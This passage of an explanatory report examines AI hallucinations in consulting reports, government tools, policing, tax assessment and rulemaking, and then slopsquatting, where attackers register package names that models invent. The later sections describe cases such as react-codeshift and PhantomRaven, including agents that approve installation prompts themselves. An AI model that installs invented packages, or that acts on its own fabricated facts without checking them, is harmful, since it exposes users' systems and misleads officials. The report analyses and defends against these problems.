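The audit power is probably the most useful of these. Deloitte had told its Australian client about one use of AI and obtained consent, but its staff then used other tools for last-minute editing. A declaration of intended uses made months earlier could easily omit such late uses. Tender terms also don't cover the government's own staff. The province's ten-year education plan also contained false citations, and its authors said the errors had probably arisen inside the government after they submitted their draft.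 The education department later described the citations as AI-generated and unacceptable.

The province kept working with Deloitte. It had already chosen the firm to review minimum staffing levels in health care, and it released that review, with 21 recommendations, in October 2026, according to NTV's *Provincial government releases core staffing review*.

### KPMG's invented case studies

KPMG, another Big Four firm, published a report in October 2025 on how organisations were using AI agents to serve their customers. The report was promotional material for potential clients, and no government had commissioned it. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after organisations named in its case studies disputed its claims about them. The International Accounting Bulletin lists four of these claims and the organisations' replies to the Financial Times.

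| Organisation | KPMG's claim about its AI agents | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, a bank | They work across investment advice, risk management and compliance | "factually incorrect" |
| Swiss Federal Railways | They help passengers plan, book and optimise journeys | "not accurate" |
| Transport for London | They predict congestion and personalise travel updates | "misleading" |
| NHS Greater Manchester | They predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals | "doesn't really align" with the apparent source |

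GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, had flagged the report. Its analysis, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, found that only 5 of the 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 led to a real source but had a reworded title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero defines a hallucinated citation broadly, since a wrong title and author can be enough even when the page exists. It also has a commercial interest in finding such citations, and the analysis ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker.

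GPTZero's comparison of the claims with their sources is more persuasive, because anyone can repeat it. Of the 33 sources it could identify, GPTZero judged that 12 supported KPMG's text, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. The article cited for UBS is real but does not describe AI agents. KPMG also cited a Japanese railway's 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In the source for KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" are people.

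Most of these sources would have passed a check that they existed, so the false claims could be caught only by checking whether the sources supported them. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed, which fits the errors well. The organisations' replies independently show that KPMG's descriptions were wrong, but the evidence that AI produced them is still GPTZero's analysis. In The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, a KPMG spokesperson said that the firm was investigating and expected its staff to check AI output. That statement does not confirm that AI caused the errors, so its role is inferred.

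The report was available for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered it, and GPTZero found chatbots citing it. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls the result "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. A health service that read about Greater Manchester's supposed AI triage might reasonably have asked for something similar, but nobody has identified a public body that did.

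### Why neither the firm nor the client opened the sources

The Australian documents show both sides of a contract unusually clearly. Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, gave a different account in a letter of apology, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The timing of the AI work can't have helped, because a colleague who had read an earlier draft carefully would have had no reason to expect new errors in the references after a formatting job.

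On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, an assistant director at the department sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Some addresses contained stray spaces, and three led to missing pages. The department planned to finish its comments the next day, leaving Deloitte one day to make corrections. But the invented academic works had no links, so exposing them required searching for their titles.

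Clients have reasons not to check a consultant's references. The department was paying for expertise and, as Rishniw put it, "the highest level of quality assurance". A department that picks apart an independent report on its own conduct can also look as if it is interfering. Looking up a book in a library catalogue would not have compromised the report's independence, but an official could understandably regard the references as Deloitte's job. Deloitte's staff had a source list and a polished set of footnotes that appeared to match it.

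People outside the contracts found the errors. Rudge knew his colleague's work well enough to doubt the book at once, and Brake contacted the researchers credited with the Canadian studies. After learning of the problem, both governments asked Deloitte to check its own reports.

### Did the findings stand?

Deloitte said in both countries that the errors did not affect its findings. In Australia, it assured the department on 22 August that the mistakes were confined to footnotes and the reference list, but on 27 August the newspaper pointed out the invented quotation in the main text. After a review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte conceded that the Amato summary had contained errors but stood by every finding and recommendation. The department agreed that the recommendations need not change.

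This position is reasonable for the technical findings. Deloitte based much of that work on the system's code, interviews and internal documents, and a nonexistent law book has no bearing on what the code does. The findings were also unwelcome to the department, because Deloitte found serious defects and could not assure the government that the system complied with the law. The department could have used the false references as an excuse to reject those findings, but it did not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that some penalties under the system were unlawful.

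The defence is weaker where Deloitte relied on published scholarship. On the day of the first complaint, it sent the department a list of "corrected" references. In place of six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book, each with its own page numbers, Deloitte cited the same chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. It replaced Adams's nonexistent article on choice and responsibility in social security with her real one on the structure of the information commissioner's office. Deloitte seems to have searched for real sources that were close enough. If it could change the source without changing the sentence, the sentence probably never depended on a source, which is what Rudge meant when he called the citations "tokens of legitimacy".

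Deloitte cited a real article by Carney under a false title, so it may well have started from a genuine source. The dispute was over whether the article supported a recommendation to rebuild the system in flexible modules. In its enquiry, the newspaper described the article as an argument against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte replied that a modular system would leave room for human judgement and so address Carney's concern. That may be true, but it shows only that the recommendation is compatible with his article.

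In the Newfoundland and Labrador report, the claim about respiratory therapists' workload is minor, and other evidence could easily support it. The claims about retention bonuses and local recruitment are a bigger problem because they are advice on how a government should spend money, and MacLeod's team had never calculated the savings. Those claims could still be correct. Four days after Brake's first story, Deloitte said that its corrections did "not impact the report findings", but replacing a citation cannot show that a bonus costs less than a new nurse. To show that, the province would need a costing based on its own pay, turnover and training figures.

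Deloitte's two reports contain work that can hold up without some of their references. KPMG could not defend its case study in the same way, because a case study's findings consist of its description of the organisation. Deloitte has admitted using AI, but neither government is known to have made a decision because of a nonexistent source, so it is only plausible that the fabrications influenced policy.

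## What went wrong when public bodies used AI to search, summarise and review?

Deloitte's government clients paid it to write reports, but public bodies also use AI themselves to look up facts, condense long documents or sort through more files than their staff could read. A false answer can then go straight to the people making a decision. They can check it, but checking uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

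### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, launched an AI assistant called Elsa on 2 June 2025. The agency was using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, the plans companies write for drug trials. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that some employees found it accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers.

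Later that month, FDA officials told a conference that they had taken critical steps to stop Elsa from hallucinating as other AI tools do, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate* (2025). About a month later, in July, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said that it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* adds that Elsa misrepresented real research. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

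NBC Palm Springs (2025), citing CNN, reported that Elsa also could not open many of the documents reviewers need to judge whether a drug or device is safe and effective. Its training data ended in April 2024. A model may still answer a question about a file it cannot open or a study it has no information about, and that answer will look no different from its others.

The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem. He said Elsa was "no different from lots of" large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. That is hard to reconcile with what officials told the conference in June. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that staff did not have to use AI tools, but that does little to help a reviewer who chooses to use one and believes its output.

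It is at most plausible that Elsa's fabrications affected a drug decision. Nobody has publicly tied one to an approval, a refusal or a delay. The employees who complained about nonexistent studies had caught those errors. Walsh admitted that Elsa can hallucinate but did not confirm any particular example, and the details come from anonymous staff.

### Australia's test of AI summaries

A summary can also fail even if nothing in it is made up. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether an LLM could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms.

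ASIC hired Amazon Web Services to run the test from 15 January to 16 February, and ASIC's regulatory reform staff served as the subject experts. Assessors scored summaries by people and by the model without knowing which were which. The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%, according to interest.co.nz. The model, Meta's Llama2-70B, did worse on every criterion, as Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reported. ASIC thought using the model could create extra work, and concluded that generative AI should "augment and not replace" what people do.

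In FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*, an ASIC official said the AI's work "wasn't misleading" but failed to capture the meaning of the submissions, whereas the human summaries had picked up the nuance and substance. An official can detect this fault only by reading the submission, because the summary contains no false reference that a check could find.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the models of 2026 are far better, so the 47% score is not a reliable guide to current tools. The method is still good, because a regulator can repeat a blind comparison with any new model before its staff start relying on it. ASIC ran its test on a parliamentary inquiry, so none of its own decisions depended on the result.

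### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care and benefits for former soldiers, was preparing to cancel contracts with private companies. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was helping, and gave the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, he built an AI tool to pick out inessential contracts, which he labelled "MUNCHABLE".

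Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent the rest of his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's investigation, quotes him as saying that the task was "not really possible" even with code, because there were 90,000 contracts, though the department counted 76,000.

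The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth $35,000, so it had overstated them nearly a thousandfold. The false values total about $37 billion. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times in a row, which should have raised suspicion even without any knowledge of the contracts.

ProPublica published parts of Lavingia's prompts with comments from experts, and he published the code. The experts objected that he had used older, general-purpose models and given the models little information about how the department works. The tool did not analyse each contract in full. That may explain some of the wrong values, since a model asked for a price may supply one even if it never received the part of the contract that states it. Lavingia acknowledged flaws in the tool and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools.

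The public code and Lavingia's account leave little doubt that AI produced the false values. It is harder to show that these values caused a cancellation. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but Lavingia said he knew that others would vet the list. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that employees reviewed each contract several times before anyone cancelled or reduced it. He also praised DOGE's work as a "commonsense precedent", although the list contained many wrong prices.

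Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica. The department's own lists had dozens fewer and contained significant errors. Without a reliable list, outsiders cannot properly match cancellations to the tool's output. Even a match would not show that the tool led to the cancellation, because a reviewer might have cancelled a flagged contract for other reasons.

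A false price is a hallucination, and it could have made a small contract look like a large saving. The "munchable" label was a judgement about whether the department needed a service, and a model can get that wrong without inventing any fact. Either error could have harmed veterans, but only the false price belongs in a record of hallucinations. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and raised the use of AI in their request. The inspector general could ask the reviewers what information they had when they decided. Until someone does, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the false values affected any cancellation.

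### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting Maccabi Tel Aviv fans for the teams' match in Birmingham on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, relying heavily on the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Prime Minister called the ban "the wrong decision".

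In a later report to the group, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The teams did not play each other that day. The chief inspector of constabulary investigated at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported that someone at the force had traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

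The chief constable, Craig Guildford, took longer to identify the cause. On 1 December he told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he apologised in a letter, which makes this an admitted case. According to PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he said he had learned about Copilot the previous Friday, while preparing the force's response to Cooke's inspection. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since they had already asked him about AI in December.

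The effect on the ban depends on what the police told the group and when.

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the safety group | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing | One wrong detail, about burned flags |
| 10 October | Letter from the officer in overall command | Exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Spoken briefing, after which the group advised the ban | None of the letter's errors repeated |
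| 24 October | Written report, for a fresh look at the ban | The West Ham match and at least seven other errors |

The group therefore received the claim about the invented West Ham match eight days after it had advised the ban. PC Gamer's headline says the decision was based on AI "making stuff up", but the match could have affected only the later decision to keep the ban. Even then it would have been a weak reason, because the sentence Cooke quotes says only that the match took place.

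More importantly, the MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the police's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Some AI material was in the letter of 10 October, before the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee did not publish which claims came from Copilot, and people could have made several of the errors without it. For example, the police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the true figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

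Another claim reversed what had happened. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Either a chatbot or an officer reading in haste could have garbled a news report in this way.

The police also had reasons for the ban that did not come from Copilot. In September they received intelligence that some people in local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Dutch officers had told the police that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although the Dutch officers later told the MPs that they had meant the disorder on both sides. On 8 October, two days before the inaccurate letter, the commander had already asked the safety group to review whether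 away fans should attend.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police's case, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted their view of Maccabi's fans. He thought the errors in the letter and report would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. AI's influence on the ban is plausible but has not been established. False claims from Copilot may have strengthened a view that the officers already held. The date of the Copilot search would help clarify its role, because a search made after 8 October could not have started the push for a ban.

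Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, told the House of Commons that the force was still considering whether to allow AI and had not authorised it. She found it extraordinary that nobody had checked the information against other sources, whether it came from AI or elsewhere, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. A list of West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the invented match. The report had also bypassed one of the force's normal checks. Cooke found that some of its contents had not gone through intelligence staff, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not helped to prepare it.

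The safety group might have caught some of the other errors, since official Dutch reports on the disorder were public. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October, and later for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group would place on it. Those requests led to the letter and the report, which contained most of the false claims. The MPs thought the group had accepted the police's recommendation on too little evidence and then given the police a chance to "harden" their case.

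In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, who was no longer chief constable, and four others. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It is also looking at whether Guildford and senior officers failed to check the written report properly. The investigation may end without disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but according to Cooke's timeline, the report could have supported only the decision to keep the ban in place.

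### A tax assessment in India

In March 2025 an Indian tax officer decided that the company KMG Wires had earned 279.1 million rupees in the year under review, although it had declared only 30.9 million. The Bombay High Court threw out the assessment on 6 October, and TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the judges' order in full.

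About nine tenths of the increase, 226.6 million rupees, came from loans that the directors had made to the company. The officer added the loans' highest balance to the company's income, including the amount the company already owed when the year began. To justify including that amount, the officer cited three court rulings that do not exist.

KMG's lawyer argued that several High Courts, including the Bombay court itself, had ruled the opposite way. If he was right, an officer searching a legal database would have struggled to find rulings that supported the calculation, but one who asked a chatbot might have been given made-up ones.

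The judges wrote that the tax department was responsible for showing where the rulings had come from. They warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results when deciding people's cases, because otherwise "mistakes like the present one creep in". The department's lawyer conceded that nobody could find the rulings and called the references an error, but by the judges' account he did not say that AI had produced them. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* calls the rulings AI-generated in its headline, which goes further than the evidence. Three nonexistent rulings in one document are good grounds for inferring AI use, but the department has not admitted it.

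The link to a decision is easier to see here than in most of the government cases. The officer used the rulings to defend the method used to calculate the sum on which a company owed tax. But the department issued a correction for the references on 22 September and kept defending the amount, which suggests the officer may have settled on the calculation first and looked for rulings afterwards.

The court had other reasons to intervene. The officer had never shown KMG how the loan figure was worked out or given it a chance to object. The officer had also added 21.6 million rupees for purchases from a supplier, mainly on the ground that it had not answered an enquiry. But the supplier had confirmed the sales and sent about 100 pages of documents nearly three weeks before the assessment. The department apologised for overlooking the documents, a mistake that no evidence links to AI.

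The judges did not decide whether KMG owed the tax. They ordered a new assessment by the end of 2025 and told the department to give the company at least seven days' notice of any ruling it meant to rely on. This precaution takes little effort, because the company's lawyers have every reason to look the rulings up.

### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations. Nobody has identified a hallucination in a rule drafted this way, so this is a risk and not yet an incident. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. According to one employee, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

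The plan is meant to save time, because writing or revising a complex regulation can take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Staff would do the rest and catch any hallucinations.

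Speed matters because a slow process can leave an outdated safety rule in force for years, and the department has fewer people to do the work. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the start of Trump's second term. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

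At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and gave Gemini some keywords, and it produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text that would go into the federal code. The presenter also reportedly described most of what goes into a rule's preamble as "word salad", but the preamble contains the agency's reasons, which courts review under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. HHS cited its missing studies in the same kind of explanatory text.

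Zerzan also set a low standard for the drafts. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, adding that the department was "flooding the zone". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving the work to a high school intern and warned that people would get hurt. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, points out that legal and policy experts usually do the work the department hopes to hand over to AI. The staff cuts are an argument for the plan, but they also leave fewer experts to notice when a draft misstates a law or an engineering standard.

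There are reasons to doubt that AI will bring a wave of new rules. In 2025 DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and promised to save 93% of the working hours. A later look at the proposal in Notice & Comment, a blog run by the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, found that the expected wave had not appeared. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the transport department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". But the idea has spread to the Treasury, which has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

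### Reading the public's comments

Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. Some now use AI to read those comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and detect their tone, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. So far, these uses are also risks rather than known incidents.

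Agencies get so many comments that they often pay contractors to read and summarise them, as a contributor to Notice & Comment points out. AI could do this much faster. The contributor also argues that agencies are less open to persuasion than the process suggests, because they have largely settled the rule before they ask for comments, and that companies and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. On that view, replacing the contractors with AI would sacrifice little careful reading.

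A tool that sorts comments into "for" and "against" omits the evidence and arguments in them, which an agency needs because it does not decide by counting votes. A transport engineer might support a rule and mention in passing that one of the studies behind it does not exist. A tool could correctly mark that comment as supportive, and an official who read only the totals would never learn about the study. This matters more if AI also drafted the proposal, because the comment period is outsiders' best chance to report invented sources before a rule takes effect.

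Lawyers have a broader worry about whether agencies can explain decisions made with AI. US law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. This seems a stronger objection to AI that helps choose a policy than to AI that sorts comments, because an official can check a label against the comment it describes without knowing how the model chose it.

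The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the group, Skerry (2026) argues that a fluent but false answer can give officials unwarranted confidence. She also cites a warning that if AI both reads public comments and drafts the replies, agencies could engage with the public only superficially. Since Public Citizen expects agencies to use AI anyway, she proposes ways to limit the harm.

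Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. An inventory can show that an agency has a comment-sorting tool, but it may not show whether anyone used the tool on a particular rule, so outsiders may have to guess. The National Student Legal Defense Network alleged in a lawsuit that the Department of Education appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments. To show that the AI also hallucinated, the group would need more specific evidence, such as a reply to an argument that no commenter had made.

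## How does an invented package name become installed software?

Trying to install a package with an invented name does no harm until someone publishes a package under that name. After that, one command can download the package and run its code, and an AI agent can issue that command itself. An invented package name therefore needs less human attention than an invented study, which can affect a policy only if an official believes it.

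### What happens during an installation

Developers build programs largely out of packages, which they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. When a developer or agent gives an installer a package's name, the installer fetches whatever the registry holds under exactly that name, usually along with other packages that package needs. The package's code may run straight away, through a setup script, or only when a program loads it. Either way, the code usually has the same access to the machine as whoever installed it, which can include passwords and keys to a company's systems.

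If nobody has published a package under the name, the registry returns a "not found" error and the developer loses a minute. But anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Once someone publishes a package under the name, the same command installs it, and the installation looks like any other.

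Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who trusts the model installs the registrant's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering common misspellings of real packages.

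Attackers cannot register every invented name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm lets an organisation own a prefix so that outsiders cannot publish under it.

In Python, the name used in code can differ from the name of the package to install, which complicates both the statistics and the defences. For example, code that loads "cv2" is correct, but the package it needs is "opencv-python". A tool that looks up "cv2" in the registry may wrongly flag it as a name the model invented.

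### How react-codeshift spread

In the best-documented case of an invented package name spreading, an LLM apparently merged the names of two real tools into "react-codeshift", which did not exist. The real tools, which update old code automatically, were jscodeshift, a general tool from Facebook, and react-codemod, from the team behind React, a popular library for building web pages.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced the name react-codeshift to a single batch of changes to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The batch added 47 AI-written "skills", which are files that tell AI agents how to do particular jobs. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift through npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. The commands included file paths inside the nonexistent package, laid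 out as they would be in a real one. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the files.

Other people then copied the repository. About 100 of the copies kept the file in the same place. One user put it in more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Another person changed the command to use a different installer but kept the package name. By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, none of them major projects. They all repeat one mistake, probably copied by people who never opened the file, but the number makes the name look well established.

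Eriksen found the name by searching npm and GitHub for commands that mentioned unpublished packages. On 14 January he registered it and published an empty placeholder. It had about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. A new package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions.

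That explanation is reasonable, but a download count doesn't identify who made the request. With so few downloads, a handful of curious developers could account for all of them. npx also prompts for confirmation before it fetches a new package, although an agent can give that confirmation itself.

The AI origin of the name is inferred from Eriksen's description of the files as LLM-generated and from the name being a typical merger. He does not quote an admission from the repository's owner. The placeholder contained nothing harmful, but the same instructions would have installed an attacker's package if the attacker had registered the name first.

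### The huggingface-cli test

Two years earlier, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had tested whether people would install a package that models had invented. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offers a tool that users run by typing "huggingface-cli". The tool comes in a package called huggingface_hub, but chatbots kept telling people to install huggingface-cli, a package that did not exist on PyPI.

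Lanyado published an empty package under that name in December 2023. He also published one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Both figures count downloads rather than people, and an automated system may download the same package every time it rebuilds a program.

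It is also unclear how many of the downloads were due to AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* mentions bad advice on forums and user error as other possible causes. User error is especially likely here, because someone who knows the tool as huggingface-cli could easily guess that the package has the same name.

The same doubt applies to Alibaba, the test's best-known victim. By February 2024, its installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator included Lanyado's package, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). The Register described Alibaba as fooled by AI, but a developer could have written that line without AI. The test is strong evidence that a plausible wrong name can attract thousands of installations. Chatbots may plausibly have caused most of them, but the test doesn't establish this.

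### Did PhantomRaven rely on invented names?

PhantomRaven is the campaign most often cited as a real slopsquatting attack. Koi Security revealed it in October 2025 after finding 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 total downloads. The packages looked harmless, but during installation they fetched code that collected developers' email addresses and details of their machines and build systems.

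Koi wrote that the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, such as "unused-imports", which resembles the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi also wrote that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. But its report contains no chatbot answer recommending any of the names, and no evidence of how any victim came to install a package.

People also shorten these names. ESLint, the code-checking tool that the real package extends, lets developers omit the "eslint-plugin-" prefix in their settings files, so "unused-imports" appears in plenty of human-written code. A developer who copied the short name from a settings file into an install command would get the malicious package even if they hadn't used AI.

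Many of the other names suggest different tricks. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described the attacker as exploiting brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. One package was labelled version 99.0.0. Such a high number is typical of dependency confusion, which Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains. The attacker guesses the name of a company's private package and publishes a public one under the same name, hoping the company's systems will fetch the public one. Several PhantomRaven names look like internal projects at GitLab or Microsoft, and an attacker would have had little reason to ask a chatbot for those.

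Later reports did not settle the question. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages and called the names slopsquatting, but they explained one large group as a bet that developers would forget to type a prefix, which is a human mistake. *PhantomRaven Wave 5*, which covers 33 packages from April 2026, explains the names as imitating packages that particular kinds of developer would search for, and does not mention AI inventing them. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, thinks slopsquatting attacks are happening but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". The unused-imports package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and she lists AI recommendations and outdated documentation as possible causes.

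The motive is also disputed. The packages' author told Misal and Raj that he meant no harm and was gathering evidence for security reports and possible rewards. Misal and Raj found that no passwords or keys appeared to have left victims' machines, but noted that the packages collected far more than such research needs and that nothing in them indicated that they were research.

PhantomRaven is therefore a plausible case. A transcript from before the campaign began in August 2025, in which a chatbot recommended several of the package names, would strengthen it. A victim's log showing an AI assistant choosing one of the packages would be stronger evidence, because it would link the invented name to an installation.

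The label has since been used more loosely. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says, despite its title, that the package names may just be randomly generated.

Churilov gives a smaller but better-documented example, in which the order of events is clear. In April 2026 he recorded models inventing an npm package name, which he withholds for safety. Someone later published malware under that name, and npm removed the package. That person may have thought of the name independently, and there is no evidence that anyone installed the package.

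### How often models invent names

The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen and colleagues (2025). In a USENIX Security paper, they had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that 19.7% of the suggested packages did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open-source models. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024.

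Churilov gave the same set of about 40,000 questions to five newer models in April 2026. In November he checked the suggested names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the checks the next day. He also compared the date of each package with the date of the model's answer, and still counted a name as invented if somebody had registered it only after the answer.

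| Model | Invented names, as a share of all package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The two studies tested different kinds of model, so the rates of 19.7% and about 4% are not directly comparable. The best model in the older study, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.59%, slightly lower than any of the five in the newer study. The top commercial models had hardly improved on these questions in about two years, but a leading open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them.

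Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them small enough to run on a laptop. Counting modules that come with Python itself as inventions would have raised the rate to 32.3%, so studies that count them can considerably overstate how often models invent packages.

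How often models invent packages also depends on the question. In Churilov's study, the rate was 2–3% for questions people had posted on the programming forum Stack Overflow, but about 5% for questions an LLM had written. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages when they gave recent models realistic programming tasks. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found 34 different package names in the install commands from a month of his own agents' work. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool he had written himself and never published. His sample is tiny, but together these results suggest that invented packages are rare in routine work and more common when someone asks for something obscure.

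Even if models rarely invent package names, an attacker can benefit when the same names recur. Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented names ten times each, and 43% of the names appeared every time. Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Anyone who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four companies. Some of the names are safe, however, including four npm names under a prefix that belongs to the Ember software project.

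Few invented names seem to have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 in the study, 25 (about 1%) had an owner within roughly six months. Some of those owners may be researchers who registered the name to protect it, as Eriksen did.

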